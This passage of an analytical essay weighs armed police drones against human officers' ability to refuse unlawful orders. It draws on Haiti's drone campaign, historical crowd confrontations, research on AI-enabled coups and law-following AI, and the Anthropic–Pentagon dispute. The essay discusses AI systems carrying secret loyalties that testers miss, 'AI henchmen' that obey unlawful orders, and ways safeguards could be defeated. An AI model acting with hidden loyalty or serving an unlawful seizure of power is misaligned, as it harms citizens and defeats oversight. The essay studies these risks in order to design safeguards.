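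The task force's drone strikes in Haiti bear on the view that a machine's accuracy determines its risk. Suppose an engineer trained an autonomous drone on those strikes and labelled every supposed gang member as a correct target. A drone that copied the pilots would score about 95%. A better one might score 99% and still kill mostly people whom police had no right to kill. Improving its accuracy would make it better at carrying out an unlawful policy. Before anyone can compare the machine with human officers, somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and in Haiti the secretive task force made that decision.

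The figure is a share of deaths, which is the wrong denominator for estimating how often drone strikes go wrong. An investigator would need to know how many strikes killed no one, how many killed at least one bystander, and how many the pilots called off. Sixty bystanders could have died in 60 separate strikes or in five, and a city would need different remedies in each case.

### What the drones have achieved

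The campaign's defenders argue that it should be judged against the gangs' violence. Global Issues reports that two gang attacks on Kenscoff in July and August 2026 killed at least 105 people, including 19 children. Prince told Paton Walsh and Hu that the police were losing a truck to ambushes every week when his company arrived, and that quicker air support had stopped these losses.

Independent sources support part of the defence. In September 2026 the UN said that security operations had helped halt the gangs' expansion in Port-au-Prince and had cleared some areas. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had enabled police to take a strategic hilltop post near Kenscoff. Asked whether drones could also do good, he nodded with resignation. But he doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to hold the districts they had recently taken.

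Events in late 2026 partly support both his points. In early November, Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026) reported that Mathias Saintil, who led a gang in the Cité Soleil slum, had been killed during a series of operations involving explosive drones. "One less gang leader," the prime minister wrote. A year earlier, RNDDH had complained that the drones had not hit a single well-known leader.

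On 19 November police and the task force raided Martissant, which lies on the main road to the south. Police said that they had killed at least 34 suspected gang members and that no civilians were hurt, according to Reuters' *Haiti police operation kills 34 suspected gang members in capital* (2026). Local media reported the use of explosive drones. Inquisitr's *Haiti police say Martissant raid killed at least 34 suspected gang members* (2026) notes that nobody had independently confirmed the toll or the claim about civilians.

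Two weeks later, Haitian police, Salvadoran troops and Vectus retook a power plant and the coast guard's headquarters in nearby Carrefour. ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026) describes many Haitians celebrating online. Their relief is good evidence of how much risk people under gang rule will accept, but weaker evidence that the risk is acceptable, since those celebrating may not live where the drones strike. IntelliNews reports that the mother of a six-year-old girl who died in one attack told researchers that the places where gangs operate are also full of innocent people raising children.

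Other gains have not lasted. During the summer of 2026 gangs regained a foothold in Bel Air and La Saline, which security forces had cleared earlier in the year. Gangs have also spread into rural areas. Prince had aimed to make the road from the northern port of Cap-Haïtien to the capital passable within a year, but 18 months later gang checkpoints still blocked it, according to Paton Walsh and Hu. The research group quoted in Small Wars Journal says gang leaders adapted by digging shelters and surrounding themselves with civilians. If so, later strikes on leaders endanger more residents than the first ones did, even with the same drone and pilot.

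It is also unclear how much the drones contributed to the progress. BINUH credits the containment of the gangs in late 2025 to several forces, including local self-defence groups and the Gang Suppression Force, a UN-authorised international mission. The mission's spokesman told Il Post that the mission uses drones only for reconnaissance. In early December 2026, the mission announced that it had arrested 40 suspected gang members in Sarthe, near the main airport, and handed a minor to child-protection officials.

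Those arrests are the closest thing to a test of the alternatives. They show that a force can sometimes capture gang members in the capital without explosive drones, though it might not have been able to do so in Martissant or Carrefour, where the gangs may have been stronger. Months of drone strikes may also have already weakened the gangs the mission faced. Still, a government that claims it has no alternative to killing needs to explain why another force could make arrests in the same city.

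### Police work or war?

The most serious objection to using Haiti as evidence about policing is that the fighting there may be an armed conflict. The gangs have military weapons, barricade whole districts and have formed a coalition called Viv Ansanm. El Salvador has sent about 2,500 troops. If the fighting is intense enough and the gangs are organised enough, the law of armed conflict applies, and many of the killings that look unlawful under police rules might be lawful.

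The UN has mostly applied the rules for police. BINUH says anyone using lethal force for the Haitian state must comply with human rights law, including its requirements of necessity and precaution. The Associated Press reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called the lethal force against gangs unnecessary, disproportionate and probably illegal. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International asks the authorities to explain which legal framework they are using. RNDDH appeals to both bodies of law.

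Prince's defence also draws on both war and law enforcement. He speaks of insurgencies and battlefields, and in a war he would be allowed to kill people for belonging to the enemy. But he also calls them evil criminals, and criminals are entitled to arrest and trial. Even under the rules of war, attackers must take precautions to spare civilians and must call off a strike if the expected harm to them is excessive. It is hard to see how an attack on a square full of children waiting for presents could pass that test if the attackers knew, or should have known, that the children were there.

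Haiti's death toll is a poor forecast for an ordinary city, because American and European police do not face gangs that hold most of a capital, and no council is likely to approve 141 drone attacks in under 11 months. Dallas is a closer match in setting, but that case involved one death in an extraordinary emergency. The two cases also differ in threat, law, machine and institution, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of oversight. When police consider using a lethal robot and decide against it, the public rarely finds out, so the known cases look more typical than they are.

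Some of the Haitian evidence applies elsewhere because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the gangs are. Even during a war, the prime minister could have published the task force's rules, told families who was responsible and ordered an inquiry into the children's deaths. A city could ask whether its own police would take these steps after a drone killed the wrong person, and whether they would still do so if a private company were flying the drone, since contractors may answer only to whoever signed the contract.

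None of these machines was autonomous, so the cases cannot show whether software would have chosen better or worse than the people in charge. But they show that a human pilot is a limited safeguard. The pilots in Haiti had live video and control until impact, and children still died in Simon Pelé. Other pilots may have seen children and steered away, which an autonomous drone might not have done. If the task force kept its recordings, an investigator could count how often pilots steered away after seeing children.

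## Whether trust survives a change of government

Some critics of police machines think a city makes a mistake if it asks only whether its police are trustworthy today. The machines may outlast the officials who bought them, and they take over the work of officers who might have refused an unlawful order. Officers have sometimes refused when governments wanted them to attack crowds. A drone pilot who sees children near a target and steers away is also refusing, on a smaller scale, to do what he was sent to do.

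A small yearly risk adds up over the life of a machine. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a government will order police to kill people unlawfully. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such order is about 18%.

US Customs and Border Protection began flying unarmed Predator drones in 2005 to watch the border. Over the next twenty years the presidency changed hands four times, and the agency also flew the drones over protests. It flew one over Minneapolis during the protests of 2020 and others over Los Angeles during the June 2025 protests against immigration raids.

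### How quickly an agency can change

ICE, an armed federal immigration agency, changed a great deal in one year. In March 2025 its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, moved to dismiss nearly all the staff of three internal watchdogs, including its civil rights office and the ombudsman for immigration detention. The department said these offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After campaigners sued, it said it would continue the work the law required, but with far fewer people.

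In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over several years. By January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. ICE had also cut recruits' basic training to about eight weeks.

Public confidence changed quickly too. In YouGov's polls, approval of ICE exceeded disapproval by about 16 percentage points in early 2025. By 7 January 2026, 52% of Americans disapproved of how the agency was doing its job and 39% approved. That day an ICE officer in Minneapolis shot Renée Good dead in her car. Minnesota's investigators said federal authorities then shut them out of the inquiry. On 24 January, federal border agents in the same city shot dead Alex Pretti, a nurse. Oversight can also tighten quickly. In February the department announced that its officers in Minneapolis would wear body cameras.

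Opinions of ICE divide sharply by party, so the polls may partly measure opinions of the president. The changes in staffing, training and oversight are better evidence. Anyone who decided in January 2025 that the agency was fit to have an armed drone would have needed to reassess it a year later. A city police force usually changes more slowly, because it doesn't answer to the president. But a federal agency can sometimes use a city's equipment, as immigration agents did with local license plate readers.

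### From Heyns's warning to AI-enabled coups

In 2013, three years before he called for a ban, Heyns warned the UN Human Rights Council that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and terrorise their own people. He repeated another writer's observation that robots "do not question their commanders or stage coups". He also thought controls had to come early, because vested interests might prevent them once the weapons existed. Aeroplanes and drones had both begun as surveillance tools and carried weapons only later.

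Christof Heyns said in 2014 that he might have underestimated how soon highly autonomous weapons would reach law enforcement. The University of Pretoria's institute for international law published his remarks in *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*.

An elected government that fears its own generals may want a force that would never stage a coup itself. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such a force could make a coup easier for whoever controls it. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and advanced AI could replace many of them.

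Davidson and his co-authors see three main dangers. A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself instead of to the law. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that testers miss. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Their scenarios involve the seizure of a whole country with AI far more capable than a police force's few armed drones, but the first two dangers could arise with much simpler machines.

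Armed machines can reduce the number of people a ruler needs to use force. Suppose a president wants to clear a square and needs 200 officers who are willing to shoot. If only 30 of the 1,000 officers in the capital would do it, he cannot carry out the plan. But if the police have 200 armed drones and one operator can control ten at a time, he needs only 20 willing operators and has 30 to choose from. If the drones were autonomous, he might need only the few technicians who can change their settings.

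Remotely operated machines can therefore pose this danger too. They preserve the chance that someone will refuse an order only to the extent that the fleet needs many different people to operate it. Requiring a human to approve each shot may add little protection if one loyal operator can approve hundreds.

Refusal can also spread, because an officer who sees colleagues lower their weapons knows he is less likely to be punished alone for doing the same. Drones running the same software would not influence one another in this way. And officers may fear that a later government will prosecute them. O'Keefe and colleagues point out in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that an AI system has no such fear. They call a system that is loyal to its user but indifferent to the law an "AI henchman".

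### Leipzig, Belgrade and Minsk

In the best-known research on the subject, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides or stopped obeying orders. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that large, peaceful crowds encourage this because officers are in less danger and may know some of the protesters.

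The correlation doesn't prove that refusal brings governments down, since officers may abandon a ruler who is already losing. Individual cases show more clearly what refusal involves.

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany, to demand reform. Thousands of police, soldiers and members of the workers' militia were waiting. Three days earlier a local newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander promising to stop counter-revolution, "with weapon in hand" if necessary. Some militia members did not report for duty. Six well-known residents, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three Communist Party officials, issued an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city.

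Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior leader in Berlin, to ask what to do. Krenz said he would call back. The crowd was much larger than expected, and Hackenberg and the police commanders ordered their men to pull back and act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz called back, most of the march was over. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

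Historians have not found a general order to shoot the marchers, so Leipzig was less a mutiny than a decision by local officials not to attack. Armed machines would have replaced the missing militia members, but they would not have overcome Hackenberg's hesitation unless he held back mainly because he doubted his men. Otherwise, they would have made a difference only if someone in Berlin could have commanded them directly.

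Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, refused to accept that he had lost an election in September 2000. On 5 October hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade, and some stormed the parliament and the state television station. Police fired tear gas, but many then withdrew or joined the crowd. Some of those who held back had made a deal. Chenoweth recounts that one officer explained that he knew his children were there.

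The night before, the opposition leader Zoran Đinđić had met Milorad Ulemek, the commander of a feared special police unit, and Ulemek agreed to keep his men out of it. Milošević conceded the next day. But Ulemek's unit had murdered one of Milošević's rivals only weeks earlier, and in 2003 members of the unit assassinated Đinđić, who was by then Serbia's prime minister. So some of the police who helped save Serbian democracy by holding back were deeply untrustworthy.

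After Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote in Belarus in August 2020, huge crowds protested in Minsk and other cities. Police detained nearly 7,000 people in the first few days, and many of them described beatings and torture. Some officers resigned, and a few filmed themselves throwing away their uniforms, but the riot police and the army stayed loyal, and Lukashenko stayed in power. Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had formed a police reserve to send if necessary, so Lukashenko might have been able to borrow willing officers from abroad.

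### How often refusal has mattered

Refusal by soldiers or police to carry out orders has sometimes decided the outcome of an uprising, but rulers can often work around it. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. In her 2011 book *Nonviolent Revolutions*, the sociologist Sharon Nepstad compared three uprisings that succeeded, in East Germany, Chile and the Philippines, with three that failed, in China, Panama and Kenya. She found that the loyalty of the security forces was critical, though six cases chosen for comparison can't show how often refusal decides the outcome.

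Protesters may also be less able to rely on refusal than before. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, although violent ones had done even worse. She suggested that campaigns had become smaller and governments had learned to divide and outlast them. In January 2026, Iran's security forces killed many protesters, and the government itself put the number of dead at more than 3,000.

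Refusal probably gives the least protection to people whom officers despise. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that received orders in July 1942 to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Its commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to take part. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it, too few to stop the massacre.

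In Bangladesh, many people died before the army refused to fire. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people were killed in the protests of July and August 2024, most shot by the security forces. On 4 August the generals decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the next day. It mattered that the country had a second armed body that could refuse after the police had obeyed.

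### Officers also kill without orders

Supporters of machines can reply that the independence that lets an officer refuse an order also lets him kill without one. The UN has accused police in Haiti of dozens of executions that no court authorised. A machine would not execute a prisoner out of anger or for a bribe, though an angry or bribed person could order it to. Heyns accepted that soldiers are capable of depravity, but noted that some also show more compassion than the law demands. He feared that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never exceed it.

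The two effects can be roughly compared. Suppose armed machines save five lives a year in ordinary policing. Suppose also that a murderous government would use them to kill 1,000 people, and that human officers given the same order would have had a 30% chance of refusing and saving everyone. Using machines would then lead to 300 more deaths per order on average. If the chance of such an order is 1% a year, the machines cause an average of three additional deaths a year and save five lives. If it is 2%, they cause six and do more harm than good.

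Nobody can estimate the chance of such an order accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%. This is a serious problem for anyone who would approve the machines based on their record in normal times, because even decades of good results would be little evidence of what a different government might do. But the calculation also assumes a fleet large enough to kill 1,000 people. A handful of drones with one explosive charge each could not do that, so the argument is much weaker against a small fleet.

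### Software that rejects unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use AI agents that refuse unlawful instructions, even from their own users. Similarly, an employee need not obey an employer's illegal instructions, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. American law also keeps many people with criminal convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces. O'Keefe and colleagues would likewise bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless someone had shown that the agents rigorously follow the law.

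One example shows what can go wrong without such a rule. A prison warden wants to punish a prisoner who was rude to a guard, so he forges a note telling the pharmacist to withhold the prisoner's medicine. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If software ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue the software, because it is not a "person" under that law, and in some states he could not sue the state either.

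Machines that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a stronger check than human conscience. If every drone in a country rejected an order to fire on peaceful marchers, a president could not get around the refusal by finding 20 human operators willing to obey. But O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods often fail and do not strongly guarantee obedience to the law. A drone might also have a secret loyalty that became apparent only when the order came.

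It is also unclear which law the software should follow. East German law made unauthorised gatherings an offence, so a machine that followed it might have helped break up the march in Leipzig, where the people who held back were not enforcing the law as it stood. A designer could instead program the machine to follow the international standard on police use of force, but a government could then object that a foreign standard had overruled its own parliament.

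O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to values that developers choose because the law, though imperfect, has more legitimacy in a republic. This is a good reason as long as the country remains a republic, but a government that wants to become a dictatorship may first change the law.

Even settled law may be hard to apply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which do not fit AI systems well. A drone's software would also have to use information that the person giving an order might have falsified to determine whether the order was lawful. If a president's staff labelled the marchers as armed attackers, the software might classify an illegal order as lawful.

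### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 showed how a supplier and a government can each distrust the other's control over the same system. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the US military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes its models from the Pentagon's supply chain.

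Anthropic did not want to rely on the government's judgement about those two uses. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after supplying them was a security risk. Both concerns are reasonable. A government that insists on no limits to how it uses a system could turn it against its own citizens, and a company that can alter the system remotely could overrule an elected government or disable equipment during an emergency.

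Courts have so far ruled differently on two parallel designations, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Morse (2026) explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the majority considered that designation a lawful use of the defence secretary's powers under a 2018 supply-chain law.

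On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood on that date.

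The case concerns the military and general-purpose software, but the same conflict could arise over a police drone. Suppose a city buys drones that reject orders to fire at crowds, and a later government tells the manufacturer to remove the restriction. The restriction would survive only if the company could withstand the consequences of refusing. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If Anthropic is right, a supplier's refusal is a weaker safeguard than it looks, and a company's owners and policies can also change.

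### Who would then have to be trusted?

A city could require two bodies, such as the police and an independent inspector, to approve each use of lethal force, so that it doesn't rely on either one alone. Davidson and his co-authors similarly want governments to make sure that no one person controls enough military AI to seize power, though any such arrangement still depends on the people who carry it out.

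| Safeguard | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|
| A separate human operator for each machine | Whoever chooses the operators |
| Software that rejects unlawful orders | The supplier, anyone who can install an update, or a legislature that changes the law |
| Approval by a second body | Whoever appoints its members |
| Permission that expires unless elected members renew it | A majority of those members |
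| A legal limit on the number of machines | Whoever can change the limit and pay for more |

Splitting approval works best when the two bodies are unlikely to fail together. If each has an independent 10% chance of coming under the control of a lawless government, the chance that both do is only 1%. But a government that has taken control of the police will probably try to control the inspector next. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that both fail is 8%, and the second approval adds very little protection. A judge with a fixed term, or an inspector appointed by a different level of government, would be harder to replace quickly.

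Two approvals also take time. Police may have only seconds to stop a gunman, so a city might let the second body block a whole operation in advance and disarm the fleet afterwards, but not approve each shot. That would do little to prevent a single wrongful killing, but it could stop a campaign like Haiti's. A leader could try to avoid the second body by creating a new force outside its authority, as Haiti's prime minister did with his task force.

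A limit on the number of armed drones requires the least trust. Five armed drones could not clear a square of 70,000 people, whoever commanded them. A later government that wanted hundreds would need time and money to buy them, which would give opponents some warning. That warning might be short if the police already had hundreds of unarmed drones, because the government might only need to attach weapons and install new software.
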